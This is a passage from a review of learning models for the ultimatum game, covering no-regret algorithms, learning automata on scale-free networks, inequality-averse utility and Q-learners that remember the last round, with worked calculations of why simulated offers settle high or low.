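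The model matches human play less closely in the ultimatum game. With a pie of 10 and two tries, the average offer is 31% of the pie and responders refuse about 15% of all offers, close to the human figure of 16%. But they refuse only 31% of low offers, whereas people refuse offers of that size at least half the time. The average offer also depends a good deal on the modeller's choice to allow only two offers, one of them an even split. In Miękisz and Ramsza (2013), *Sampling Dynamics of a Symmetric Ultimatum Game*, players who sample can also use an intermediate offer, which adjusts to their belief about the average offer. That offer converges to about 15%.

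In Lahkar and Mahanta's model, the low offer stays at 1 and the high offer stays at half the pie, so the gap between them grows with the size of the pie, a. A pie above 4 means that the low offer is worth less than a quarter of the total. Lahkar and Mahanta read their results as showing that high stakes encourage high offers. This seems wrong, or at least badly put, because multiplying every payoff by ten would leave all the comparisons between averages unchanged. They cite the experiment by Andersen and colleagues in support, but the shares offered in that experiment were smaller when the sums were larger.

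A more basic difficulty is that the responder in an ordinary ultimatum game sees the offer before she answers, so she knows without testing that accepting 1 gives her 1 and refusing it gives her nothing. Osborne and Rubinstein concede a similar point about the centipede game, where their rule makes sense only if players don't understand the game's structure. The rule suits agents that choose a threshold in advance and observe only their payoffs much better than it suits people who can see the offer.

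### Learning without regret

A player who stayed in the two-try state would have cause to complain. With a pie of 10, a proposer who keeps reconsidering earns about 5.6 per game on average, and one who always offered 1 would earn 6.2. Computer scientists call this kind of shortfall regret. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines it over n rounds as

regret = (total payoff of the best fixed option − total payoff earned)/n

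where the best fixed option is the one that would have earned most against the opponent's actual moves. A no-regret algorithm brings this figure down to zero, or below, as n grows, whatever the opponent does.

That is harder than it sounds. An algorithm that always picks the option with the best record so far can fail completely, because an opponent who predicts each choice can make it the wrong one. Hartline shows that every algorithm without randomness has this weakness. One that works is exponential weights, which chooses each option with probability proportional to

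(1 + ε)^(U/h)

where U is what the option would have earned in total so far, h is the largest possible payoff in a round and ε is the learning rate. With m options and a suitable learning rate, expected regret after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln m/n). For a proposer with two offers who can earn up to 9, this comes to 0.15 per round after 10,000 rounds. The algorithm needs to know what the options it didn't choose would have earned, so a proposer would have to find out after each round whether the responder would have taken his other offer.

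No-regret learning rules out the two-try state, but it allows every split at which the offer equals the threshold. Each of these splits is a Nash equilibrium, so two players who play the same one every round have no regret, whether the offer is 1, 20 or 35 out of 40.

Patterns that move between splits can pass the test too. In the minigame with a pie of 10, suppose the proposer alternates between high and low offers, and the responder is set to refuse low offers in the rounds when the offer is high and to accept them in the rounds when it is low. The proposer averages 7, against 5 from always offering high and 4.5 from always offering low. The responder averages 3, and no fixed answer would have given her more. Neither player would gain by switching to one fixed option throughout, so game theorists call the pattern a coarse correlated equilibrium.

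In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) prove that for any regret-free equilibrium of a two-player game, such as a regret-free split in the ultimatum game, there is a pair of no-regret algorithms that converges to it when they play each other. Both algorithms follow a shared schedule of moves that produces the chosen equilibrium, and each tracks whether the other is following it. After enough violations, an algorithm permanently switches to a standard no-regret method, which protects it against any opponent.

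The theorem applies to the ultimatum game if the same two players meet repeatedly and choose offers and thresholds from a finite list before each round. One pair of no-regret algorithms will then settle on an even split, and another pair on the minimal offer. A designer could also make the algorithms converge to the equilibrium that scores best on a chosen criterion, as long as there is only one such equilibrium. Total payoff doesn't meet this condition because every deal divides the same 40 units.

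The theorem doesn't cover large populations with changing partners. It also doesn't solve the agreement dilemma for two players whose algorithms come from different designers. If one follows a schedule for offers of 20 and the other a schedule for offers of 5, both will detect violations and fall back on their standard methods. Their regret guarantees still hold, but the theorem doesn't establish what split they will reach, or whether they will reach one.

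A stricter standard, no-swap-regret, sometimes narrows the possible outcomes. It also requires that a player could not gain by replacing every use of one option with another. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies two sellers with equal costs who compete on price. Some ordinary no-regret learners can keep prices high, but any two that meet the stricter standard drive prices down almost to cost. In the ultimatum game, the stricter standard doesn't narrow the outcomes, because when the offer matches the threshold, neither player can gain from any replacement.

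Maiti and colleagues also warn that showing some no-regret learners can reach an outcome does not establish what a particular one will do. That depends on how the algorithm explores and updates. For example, exponential weights with a very small learning rate changes a player's probabilities in nearly the same way as the replicator equation changes a population's shares. On the minigame, that equation can end at high or low offers depending on where it starts.

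## Continuous-action learners on a network

Computer scientists mostly study the ultimatum game to build software agents that can bargain with people and with one another. Zhong, Kimbrough and Wu (2002), in *Cooperative Agent Systems*, let two such agents divide 63 units. The proposer kept the average payoff of each offer it had tried, and the responder kept separate averages for accepting and refusing each offer it had received. Both usually chose the option with the best average and occasionally tried another. The proposer settled on an offer below 10 each time, and the responder accepted it. A responder that judges each offer separately soon finds that accepting 3 earns 3 more than refusing it, so carrying out a threat to refuse low offers always reduces its payoff.

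The same kind of proposer adapts to the responder's limit. Against a responder programmed to refuse anything under 40 out of 100, it learned to offer 40. When the limit rotated between 40, 50 and 60, it always offered 60. This is the best offer for a proposer that can't remember the last round, because 60 is always accepted and earns the proposer 40, while 50 is accepted two times in three and earns 33 on average.

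When both agents learned and remembered the last round, offers settled at 55 or 56. Zhong and colleagues do not explain why offers did not settle at 50, but a rule in the responder's program at least explains why they stayed high. Once the responder accepted an offer, it made that offer its new minimum and refused anything lower.

### A learner with a mean and a spread

De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2008), in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, wanted agents that could choose any amount between 0 and 10. Keeping an average for every possible offer doesn't work there, because there are infinitely many. They used continuous-action learning automata, which store only two numbers, a mean μ and a spread σ. These define a bell curve over possible actions. In each round the automaton tries two actions, the mean itself and a value x drawn from the curve, and gets a payoff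 for each. It then changes its mean by

λ · (β(x) − β(μ))/σ · (x − μ)/σ

where β(x) and β(μ) are the two payoffs and λ is the learning rate, 0.02 in these experiments.

Suppose a proposer has a mean of 4 and a spread of 1, and the responder accepts any offer of 3 or more. If the proposer draws 3.5, the payoff is 6.5 for the draw and 6 for the mean, so the mean changes by 0.02 × 0.5 × (−0.5), or −0.005. If it draws 4.5, the payoffs are 5.5 and 6, and the mean also changes by −0.005. The offer falls in both cases because the mean moves towards a draw with a higher payoff than its own and away from a draw with a lower one.

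The spread changes by

λ · (β(x) − β(μ))/σ · [((x − μ)/σ)² − 1] − λK(σ − σ_L)

The expression in square brackets is negative if x is within one spread of the mean and positive if it is further out. A good draw therefore narrows the search if it is near the mean and widens it if it is far away. The last term gradually reduces the spread towards a tiny minimum, σ_L, so that the automaton stops experimenting. De Jong and colleagues set K to only 0.001 because, with a large K, the automata usually stopped exploring before they had found a good strategy.

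Automata of this kind provably find at least a local optimum if payoffs change smoothly with the action. Payoffs in the ultimatum game don't change smoothly, because an offer just above the responder's threshold earns the proposer almost as much as it can get, while an offer just below it earns nothing.

### Two changes and a shortcut

This jump in payoffs can make the update far too large when one of the two actions succeeds and the other fails. For example, if a proposer has a mean of 4 and a spread of 0.01 and faces a threshold of 4.005, offering the mean earns nothing, while a draw of 4.01 earns 5.99. The formula would raise the mean by 0.02 × 599 × 1, or about 12, which is more than the whole sum. De Jong and colleagues report means that jumped past a billion. They therefore limited the payoff difference, after division by the spread, to between −1 and 1, which reduces the rise in this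 example to 0.02.

If both actions fail, both payoffs are zero and the formula leaves the mean unchanged, even if the mean is unreasonable. De Jong and colleagues replace β(μ) in such rounds with an artificial payoff. For a proposer, this payoff is μ − x, which makes the change in the mean proportional to (x − μ)² and therefore never negative. For a responder, it is x − μ, which reverses the sign of the change. So when both actions fail, the proposer raises its offer and the responder lowers its threshold.

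As a simplification, each agent uses one automaton to set both its offer and its threshold. An agent with a value of 3 offers 3 as proposer and refuses anything less as responder. De Jong and colleagues argue that people mostly accept what they would themselves offer, and that an agent's offer and threshold converged anyway in small trials with separate automata.

### The network and its members

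Agents play only with their neighbours in a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have many links and most agents have few. The modeller builds the network by adding agents one at a time and linking each to one, two or three existing agents, chosen with probability proportional to the number of links they already have. In each game, one of the two neighbours is chosen at random to propose.

Half the learners start near 0.01 and half near 4.5. Some populations also contain fixed agents, which always offer 4.5, refuse anything less and never learn. They represent people, and the learners are supposed to learn from them what a good split is.

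In some simulations, agents can drop partners, which de Jong and colleagues call rewiring. A responder cuts its link to a proposer with a lower strategy than its own with a probability equal to the difference between their strategies divided by 10. For example, a responder at 4.5 drops a proposer at 1 with probability 35%. The responder then links to a random neighbour of the proposer it dropped. Agents can't cut a link that is either agent's last.

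### What the populations learned

De Jong and colleagues ran each simulation for 3,000 games per agent and repeated it 50 times. These are the average strategies, and the shares of proposals that succeeded afterwards, in populations of 50:

| Fixed agents | Strategy, no rewiring | Agreement, no rewiring | Strategy, rewiring | Agreement, rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 63% | 0.01 | 63% |
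| 30% | 2.87 | 59% | 4.45 | 81% |
| 50% | 4.12 | 70% | 4.47 | 89% |
| 80% | 4.47 | 87% | 4.49 | 96% |

Without fixed agents, the learners' average falls to almost zero, whether or not they can drop partners. The reported averages include the fixed agents, so the learners did worse than the second row suggests. With 30% fixed agents and no rewiring, the learners averaged about 2.2. They took nearly 2,600 games each to settle, close to the limit of 3,000, so some of these populations were probably still changing at the end. With rewiring, they settled after about 530 games.

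Much smaller groups of fixed agents are effective when agents can rewire. In populations of 100 with rewiring, making 10% of the agents fixed was enough to bring the average strategy close to 4.5. Population size hardly matters. With a third of the agents fixed, the average strategy was about 3 without rewiring and 4.5 with it, in populations from 10 to 10,000.

The agreement figures are harder to interpret. De Jong and colleagues measured agreement by freezing all strategies and letting every agent propose to each of its neighbours. They describe a scale from 0 to 1, but agents with a single strategy can't score below one half, because when two neighbours have different strategies, the higher one's proposal succeeds even if the lower one's fails. Agreement of 59% therefore means that only 18% of neighbouring pairs can make a deal whichever of them proposes, and 81% means that 62% can. Rewiring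 helps more than it appears to from the raw figures. But comparing the agents with people, who agree 80–90% of the time, makes the agents look better than they are, because human pairs have no such minimum.

In this test, responders accept offers up to 1% below their threshold, to allow for noise in what they have learned. This margin is useful at 4.5 but tiny at 0.01, which is why a population at 0.01 still rejects 37% of proposals.

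Agents rewired fewer than 1,000 times in a typical simulation, which for 100 agents is less than once in 300 games. This rare rewiring was still enough to reshape the network. With 10% fixed agents, one agent ended up linked to 70 of the 100. De Jong and colleagues conclude that learners seek out agents that set the desired example. This is plausible, but the seeking is indirect, since an agent that drops a partner gets a random neighbour of that partner, not one it knows to be generous.

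Two other mechanisms did not help. Reputation made no significant difference. It raises offers among imitators who know which deals a responder has accepted, but here agents used it only to choose or drop partners. With 50 agents, only about a quarter of the reports an agent received were about one of its neighbours. Letting agents decline to play made results worse. Only about half of the games took place, and agents that avoided partners unlike themselves had little chance to learn from them.

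### Why the learners sink

De Jong and colleagues call the fall to zero an artifact of the learning process. The update rules make agents adapt downward faster than upward, so two automata learning each other's strategy drive each other's strategies down.

If two learners start with strategies of 4.5 and 1 and small spreads, they meet at about 2.2, a third of the way up the gap. When the higher learner proposes, the deal succeeds, but a lower offer would have earned it more, so its strategy falls. The lower learner gets the same offer whatever its threshold, so its strategy doesn't change on average. When the lower learner proposes, the deal fails, and the artificial payoffs raise its strategy and reduce the higher learner's. With a learning rate of 0.02, each of these three changes averages about 0.014. After each learner has proposed once, the higher one has therefore moved down by about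 0.028 and the lower one up by about 0.014, and the meeting point assumes they continue at that rate.

The limit on payoff differences matters once they are close together. Suppose both are near 2. In many rounds, one of the two trial deals succeeds and the other fails. When a deal fails, the proposer loses 8 and the responder loses 2. Unequal losses like these moved Page and Nowak's players towards an even split when they had to demand exactly what they offered. Here the limit cuts both losses to the same size, so their opposing effects cancel. A proposer whose deals succeed still earns slightly more by offering slightly less, and since nothing offsets this small gain, both learners move down to zero.

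The rule for complete failures is only part of the cause. It moves both sides by the same amount on average, so by itself it doesn't lower their average strategy. But the size of the move does not depend on how much each side lost. When an offer of 1 fails, the proposer loses 9 and the responder loses 1. If each conceded in proportion to its loss, the two learners that start at 4.5 and 1 would meet at about 2.9, slightly above the middle of the gap.

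Using one automaton for both roles doesn't cause the collapse either. If losses counted in full, a single automaton should lead to a nearly even split. With separate automata, offers could still fall, because nothing rewards a responder for raising its threshold. In one of de Jong and colleagues' small trials, two learners with separate offers and thresholds played each other and a fixed agent that offered 4.5 and accepted 1. Both learners started with offers of 4.5 but soon offered and accepted 1. Using one automaton looks harmless in these experiments only because the limit on payoff differences removes the pressure that would otherwise keep single-strategy agents near an even split.

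These calculations assume small spreads and ignore the network, but they can be checked against the number of fixed agents needed to raise the learners' strategies. A learner below 4.5 moves up one step when it proposes to a fixed agent and on average does not move when it responds to one, so it gains half a step per game. Two learners with different strategies lose a total of one step over two games, or a quarter of a step per player per game. The two effects balance if a third of a learner's games are against fixed agents, or somewhat fewer if the learners are already close together. In the simulations without rewiring, learners began to move away from the minimum when about 30% of the population was fixed.

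The automaton doesn't drift toward low values in every game. De Jong and Tuyls also used it in a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pool and can fine partners who contribute less than they do. Without any fixed agents, the learners settled on contributions of about 7 out of 10, the level at which the more generous half had started.

The fall to 0.01 is weak evidence about self-interested learners in general, because it depends on a limit that de Jong and colleagues introduced to stop strategies from jumping out of range. A much lower learning rate might prevent most of those jumps while preserving the difference between a large loss and a small one. Agents with a single strategy should then end up near an even split without any preference for fairness.

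### Agents that dislike inequality

A more direct way to keep offers up is to change what the agents value. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, did this with a utility function from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two players who receive xᵢ and xⱼ, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

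The first term is the player's own money. The second is the discomfort of having less than the other player, and the third is the discomfort of having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is between 0 and 1, and that it is no larger than α because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. They put no upper limit on α. A player with an α of 4 would give up a dollar to make somebody who has more lose $1.25.

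The responder's threshold follows in a few lines. Suppose she receives an offer p of less than half of a sum of 1. If she accepts, she gets p and the proposer gets 1 − p, so she is behind by 1 − 2p. Her utility is

p − α(1 − 2p)

If she refuses, both get nothing, and her utility is zero. She is therefore willing to accept if p(1 + 2α) is at least α, or

p ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

When α is zero, the responder accepts any offer. The smallest share she accepts is 20% when α is 1/3, one third when α is 1, and 40% when α is 2, and it approaches but never reaches 50% as α grows. She also accepts any offer above half, because the money she would lose by refusing outweighs her dislike of the inequality.

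A proposer who adds a cent to a low offer loses that cent and narrows the gap by two cents. He prefers the higher offer only if β is above one half, in which case he offers an even split. Otherwise he offers exactly the responder's threshold, if he knows it. If he doesn't, he has to weigh the money he would save with a lower offer against the greater risk of refusal.

In De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck's model, the proposer used an automaton to learn how to divide a sum of 100, starting from an even split. The responder followed a fixed rule, refusing any offer that gave it negative utility. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.3, its threshold was 0.6/2.2, or about 27%, and the proposer learned to leave it 27.7 on average. When the responder couldn't refuse, the proposer left it nothing, but gave it half when β was 0.7.

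The strongest evidence for this utility function comes from games in which people behave selfishly. In the market game that Roth and Erev simulated, Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that the seller gets everything, however much the players dislike inequality. No single buyer can prevent an unequal outcome, so each does better by outbidding the others. A similar argument applies when several responders compete for one proposer's offer. When Güth, Marchand and Rullière ran such an experiment, the average threshold fell below 5% by the fifth and last round. The same function can therefore explain why people refuse offers in the ultimatum game but not in markets. Roth and Erev's self-interested learning can also explain this difference, at least over the medium run, so the difference can't settle which account is right.

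Gale and colleagues objected that building in a taste for fairness leaves its origin unexplained, and the same objection applies here. The 27% in the automaton experiment follows from the modellers' choice of 0.6 for α. The proposer only has to find the lowest offer that a preset responder will accept, as Zhong and colleagues' proposer did when the limit was 40. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck acknowledge that models of inequality aversion don't explain how fair behaviour develops over repeated interactions. To explain that, a modeller would have to let α vary, start it at or near zero, and show why agents with higher values earn more or become more common.

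Using fixed agents also means choosing the outcome in advance. The learning rule does not refer to 4.5, so enough fixed agents at 2 or 7 should draw learners to those values just as well. De Jong and colleagues see this as an advantage, because they want designers to be able to teach a population whatever split its human users prefer.

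## Q-learners who remember the last round

De Jong and colleagues' learners reached high offers only by adapting to fixed agents that already insisted on them. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) obtained even splits from self-interested learners without such agents. In their model, two learners play each other repeatedly and remember what both did in the last round. If they learn slowly and give enough weight to future payoffs, most pairs settle on an even split.

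Zheng and colleagues conclude that self-interest is sufficient to explain fairness. It is sufficient in their model, but there a responder's refusal can change what the same proposer offers next, which can't happen in a one-off game. When some of the same researchers later removed the responder's demands from the proposer's memory, self-interested learners went back to low offers.

### Nine states and three choices

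The proposer can offer a low share, half or a high share of a sum of 1, and the responder chooses its threshold from the same three values. In most runs, these are 30%, 50% and 80%. Both players choose at the same time, so the responder doesn't see the offer first. The only information a learner has about its situation is the state, which consists of the offer and threshold from the previous round. There are nine possible states.

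Each learner has a table with a row for every state and a column for every choice. The entries are Q-values, and each one estimates how much the learner will earn from now on if it makes that choice in that state. The players take turns as proposer, so each keeps one table per role. A learner nearly always makes the choice with the highest Q-value in the current row, but 1% of the time it chooses at random. After the round it updates the entry it has just used:

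Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a the choice and π the payoff. The term with "max" is the highest Q-value in the row for the new state, s′, so it estimates the payoff from the rest of the game. The discount factor γ determines how much future payoffs count, and the learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old. Roth and Erev's learners did not estimate future payoffs or remember the last round.

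Suppose α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, and a pair keeps agreeing on 30%. If the responder currently values its low threshold at 2, its next payoff of 0.3 raises this to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.9 × 2) = 2.01. The value keeps rising towards 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, which is what 0.3 in every round is worth when each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. By the same calculation, half in every round is worth 5.

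### When pairs settle on half

When proposers can offer 30%, 50% or 80%, nearly every pair settles on an even split if the learning rate α is small enough and the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. If learners overwrite past experience quickly (high α) or give little weight to future rewards (low γ), low offers and low acceptance thresholds usually prevail. Offers of 80% persist only among proposers with both a high α and a low γ.

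Fair choices also become less common as the low offer rises. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, nearly all choices are fair when the low offer is 10%, compared with about 80% at 25% and about half at 45%. Changing the high offer makes little difference. Zheng and colleagues found much the same when the players kept fixed roles or drew them at random each round.

These figures are averages over 100 pairs. A pair rarely changes its split once it has settled, so a fair share of 80% means that roughly 80 of the 100 pairs ended on an even split, not that each pair splits the sum evenly 80% of the time.

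Zheng and colleagues see a resemblance to human responders, because about four in five of the model's responders would refuse the low offer when it is below 20%. But responders in settled pairs almost never get an offer they would refuse. Deals between settled players fail mainly when one of them chooses at random, which should prevent a deal in fewer than 1% of rounds, whereas people reject about 16% of offers.

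### How pairs get there

During roughly the first 60,000 rounds, the learners abandon combinations that don't produce deals. Responders give up the high threshold first, since it fails most often. High offers always succeed, but proposers soon drop them because they leave the proposer only 20%. A low offer with a threshold of half also disappears, since it earns both sides nothing. The three remaining combinations all produce deals: a low offer with a low threshold, an offer of half with a threshold of half, and an offer of half with a low threshold.

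The last of these doesn't survive because the proposer discovers that a low offer succeeds and switches to it. The responder could have prevented this by raising its threshold, but it earns 0.5 with either threshold, and every round reinforces the one it happens to be using.

Once a pair is at the low split, where the responder accepts 30%, the responder sometimes demands half. In some pairs the proposer then raises its offer, and both learners stay at the new split because it pays them in every round. In others the proposer keeps its offer low, and the responder earns nothing for a while before going back to accepting 30%. Early on, a pair can also leave an even split if the responder lowers its threshold by accident and the proposer then offers less. After the Q-values have settled, random choices rarely move a pair away from either split.

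When agents remember the last round, a responder that already receives half has a reason to keep threatening to reject lower offers, a reason it did not have in the one-off minigame. The next state includes the responder's threshold, so if the responder lowers it, it still gets half in that round, but the proposer can see the change and offer less in the next one.

### What a refusal is worth

A simple calculation shows why the future has to weigh heavily. Take a pair with fixed roles, and suppose the responder can get half from now on if it first refuses a low offer of l for n rounds. Accepting l in every round is worth l/(1 − γ). Refusing for n rounds and then receiving half is worth γⁿ × 0.5/(1 − γ). Refusing is therefore better if

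γⁿ > 2l

With γ at 0.9 and l at 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.656 after four rounds and 0.590 after five, so the responder can refuse up to four times and still come out ahead. With l at 0.45, a single refusal only breaks even. If γ is 0.1, even one refusal leaves the responder better off only when the low offer is below 5%, which fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that short-sighted responders accept 30%.

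The proposer faces a similar choice. If it expects the responder to give in after n refusals, it does better to keep offering l than to offer half at once, as long as γⁿ > 0.5/(1 − l). With γ = 0.9, the two limits compare as follows.

| Low offer | Refusals the responder can afford | Refusals the proposer can afford | Fair choices in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 5 | nearly all |
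| 25% | 6 | 3 | about 80% |
| 30% | 4 | 3 | 80–85% |
| 45% | 0 | 0 | about half |

The responder can hold out longer because it has more to gain in proportion to what it already gets. Moving from 10% to half multiplies its income by five, while the proposer's share falls from 90% to half. When the responder's smaller share is 45% instead of 10%, neither side gains much by holding out, and about half of the simulated pairs end up at each split.

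Q-learners approximate this calculation using estimates from the rounds they have played. If the proposer usually gives in after one refusal, the responder's estimate for demanding half rises towards 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, which is more than the 3 it gets from accepting 30%. But the responder has to try the higher threshold by chance, and the proposer must already have learned to answer it with a better offer. The approximation is loose enough that about half of the pairs settle on an even split at l = 0.45, where the responder never gains by refusing. Presumably most of these pairs reached the even split early and had no reason to leave it.

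The learning rate affects how proposers react to a refusal. A proposer at the low split of 30% values its low offer at 0.7/(1 − 0.9), or 7, and a permanent move to half at 5. One refusal lowers the first value to

(1 − α) × 7 + α × 0.9 × 5 = 7 − 2.5α

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a learning rate α of 0.1, one accidental refusal leaves the proposer's estimated value of offering 30% at 6.75, still well above the 5 it expects from offering half. With α above 0.8, a single refusal takes the estimate below 5, and the proposer offers half to a responder that would have accepted 30%. Zheng and colleagues derive the general boundary, α = 0.2/(0.7 − 0.5γ), which matches their simulations well except when γ is close to 1. Above this boundary, proposers change their offers too erratically for responders to learn which demands work. At α = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, pairs that had just agreed on 30% moved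 to an offer of half in 47% of cases, even though the responder would still have accepted 30%.

### Does self-interest suffice?

A fixed pair that remembers earlier rounds is playing a repeated game, where standard theory already allows offers well above the minimum. A responder can gain by refusing 30% in one round if that brings an offer of half in the next, so the threat to refuse is credible. Nowak and colleagues' responders also gained better later offers by refusing, but through their reputation among strangers.

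According to the folk theorem of repeated games, if players care enough about the future, any feasible division that gives each player more than they can guarantee themselves can be an equilibrium. In Zheng and colleagues' game, a responder can always get 30% by accepting everything, and a proposer can always keep 20% by offering 80%. An equilibrium can therefore give the responder any average share between 30% and 80%.

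Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove a version of this for Q-learners that remember a limited number of rounds. Such learners can come arbitrarily close to almost any of these divisions if they value the future highly, remember enough rounds, learn slowly and start with Q-values close to those of the chosen equilibrium. The equilibria are subgame-perfect, so none of them relies on an empty threat. Self-interested Q-learners can therefore settle on an even split, but they can settle on 35% or 70% just as well, depending on their initial Q-values.

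There is still some reason to expect an even split. At γ = 0.9, a responder that holds out for 80% instead of accepting half still comes out ahead after four refusals, but a proposer that holds out for half instead of conceding 80% comes out ahead after as many as eight. Comparing these limits favours half over any other division, higher or lower, if both players are equally patient. It is unclear whether Q-learners would settle on half if they had a longer list of offers. Zheng and colleagues included no offers between 30% and half, so a responder couldn't ask for 35% or 40%. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, to handle continuous offers.

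*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* describes a lattice study without fixed offers. Its Q-learners choose whether to raise, lower or keep their current offer and threshold, and two separate factors control the size of these adjustments. Fairness was higher when the two factors were unequal. It was also higher than among imitators on the same lattice, and it again depended on valuing both past experience and future rewards. This is some evidence that fairness among Q-learners doesn't depend on giving them half as a preset offer.

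### What the proposer remembers

*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* tests Zheng and colleagues' claim more directly. In one set of simulations, the proposer remembers only its own last offer, while the responder still remembers both choices. The offers, learning rate and discount factor are the same as before. When both players learn only from their payoffs, they end at the low offer.

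A rough calculation suggests why. With full memory, the proposer has a separate row in its Q-table for rounds that follow a demand for half. It can learn to offer half in that row while still valuing low offers highly elsewhere. A proposer that remembers only its own offer uses the same row whether the responder accepted or refused. Each refusal then takes 1% off the value of a low offer, so it takes 34 refusals in a row to lower that value from 7 to below 5. The responder loses more than it gains if it has to refuse more than four times.

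Proposers in an ordinary experiment are between these two set-ups. They know whether the responder accepted, but not what else she would have accepted. A proposer who has just offered half can't tell a firm responder from one who would have taken 30%, whereas Zheng and colleagues' proposers can. The review says that the choice of state is unsettled in this field, and that other learning models may reproduce the same human behaviour. Self-interest is therefore enough to produce a fair split only under a particular assumption about information, and the assumption in *Decoding fairness* favours responders.

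### Fifty neighbours and 100 million rounds

Zheng and colleagues also placed 50 learners in a ring, where each played its two neighbours. More than 80% of choices were fair in the long run, as in the two-player simulations. Each learner kept separate Q-tables for its two neighbours, so what it learned from one had no effect on how it treated the other. The ring therefore amounts to 50 independent pairs, although they present it as an extension to a population. The result doesn't show that Q-learners reach even splits when they change partners or have to use the same strategy with everyone.

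The simulations are also extremely long, with each pair playing 100 million rounds before Zheng and colleagues measured its behaviour. Without a break, at one round a minute, this would take 190 years, and the first phase alone would take six weeks. The results can apply to software that plays very fast, but they are weak evidence of what people could learn in a laboratory session.

Stability after 100 million rounds at a discount factor of 0.9 does not prove that a state is permanent. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, studied Q-learners without memory in price competition and similar games. If these learners keep exploring, only the Nash equilibrium survives in the long run. But high prices can last a very long time, because random exploration keeps restoring inflated Q-values, and the time to reach equilibrium grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor.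 This result doesn't carry over directly to learners with memory, since their threats can make other outcomes equilibria.

People in fixed pairs seem to use refusals to bargain. Slembeck (1999), in *Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining*, found more competitive behaviour and more conflict when people faced the same opponent repeatedly than when they changed opponents. He also identified a significant number of "tough" players alongside fair ones. These results resemble the early phase of the simulations, when many deals fail, much more than the near-perfect agreement at the end. People also refuse low offers from strangers they will never meet again. Repeated play can explain those refusals only if people carry over habits from dealing with familiar partners.

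### When a single refusal is too short

Putting more weight on the future doesn't always favour fair offers. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) studies players who repeat the two-offer game with the same partner. These players inherit fixed rules instead of learning, and the more successful rules spread through separate populations of proposers and responders. After each round, the game continues with probability δ.

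The rules depend only on the partner's last choice. A *compliant* player, whether proposer or responder, starts by choosing half and then copies its partner's last demand or offer. Other players always choose half, always choose low, or do the opposite of what their partner last did.

Two compliant players split evenly in every round. But a proposer who always offers low can exploit a compliant responder, who refuses in the first round and accepts from then on. This proposer earns δ(1 − l) per round on average, where l is the low offer, while a compliant proposer earns 1 − h, where h is the high one. Low offers therefore pay once δ is above

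(1 − h)/(1 − l)

This is also the critical share of accepters in the one-off minigame, but here it determines how much of the game must remain after the one refusal. With offers of 50% and 5%, the limit is about 0.53, which corresponds to a game that lasts just over two rounds on average.

In longer games, the compliant proposer needs a partner who always demands half. Mandal and colleagues show that this pair resists players who always offer and accept the low share, however long the game is. But it doesn't resist a combination of compliant responders and proposers who always offer low. While proposers offer half, a compliant responder earns as much as a firm one, so compliant responders can become more common by chance. Proposers who always offer low can then exploit them.

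In simulations of finite populations with mutation, fairness was higher at δ = 0.3 than at δ = 0.9 when selection was strong enough to matter. In large populations, fairness dropped sharply near the critical value. Greater weight on the future instead raised fairness among Zheng and colleagues' learners, because their responders could learn to keep refusing, whereas a responder who gives in after one round makes it worthwhile for the proposer to wait.

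Mandal and colleagues have both players choose simultaneously in each round, which they acknowledge is unlike the usual ultimatum game. In a follow-up, *Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026), the responder moves after the offer. The players divide a resource that can be depleted, and fairness prevails mainly when the resource regrows quickly.

### A second table for fairness

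The main simulations in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* keep the full memory of both choices but give each learner a second Q-table. The first table records payoffs as before. The second records a reward r in every round in which both players earn the same. The learner then chooses according to

(1 − ω) × payoff value + ω × fairness value

where ω is the weight it puts on fairness. With roles fixed and a low offer of 30%, about 85% of choices are fair when only payoffs count. Adding the fairness objective brings proposers' offers of half close to 100%.

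Responders react less predictably. With r at 0.2 and ω at 0.2, they mostly demand half, much as self-interested responders do. At ω = 0.5, most of them lower their threshold to 30%, although proposers now always intend to offer half. At ω = 0.8, most demand half again.

At moderate pressure, proposers offer half because of their own fairness objective, so responders no longer need to threaten to reject low offers. A low threshold then has a small advantage because it lets a responder collect 0.3 when a proposer makes a low offer by accident. The paper calls such responders "forgiving" and compares them with people who overlook an occasional unfair act.

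Responders return to demanding half at strong pressure because of how the model defines fairness. If the responder refuses, both players earn zero, and since their payoffs are equal, both receive the fairness reward. Leaving later rounds aside, accepting an accidental offer of 30% is worth 0.3(1 − ω) to the responder, and refusing it is worth 0.2ω. Refusing is therefore better when ω is above 0.6, which lies between the two settings at which the simulated responders behaved differently. If the reward required a successful deal, responders would not have this reason to become strict again. Fehr and Schmidt's utility function also treats two payoffs of zero as equal, so the model's definition is not unusual.

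The fairness objective matters more when the proposer remembers only its own last offer. In those simulations the proposer cared only about its own payoff, and offers rose from low to half as the responder gave fairness more weight and received a larger reward for it. A responder that gets a large enough reward for refusing can keep refusing until the proposer learns, while one that cares only about its own payoff soon does better by accepting.

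## Neural-network and language-model agents trained to bargain

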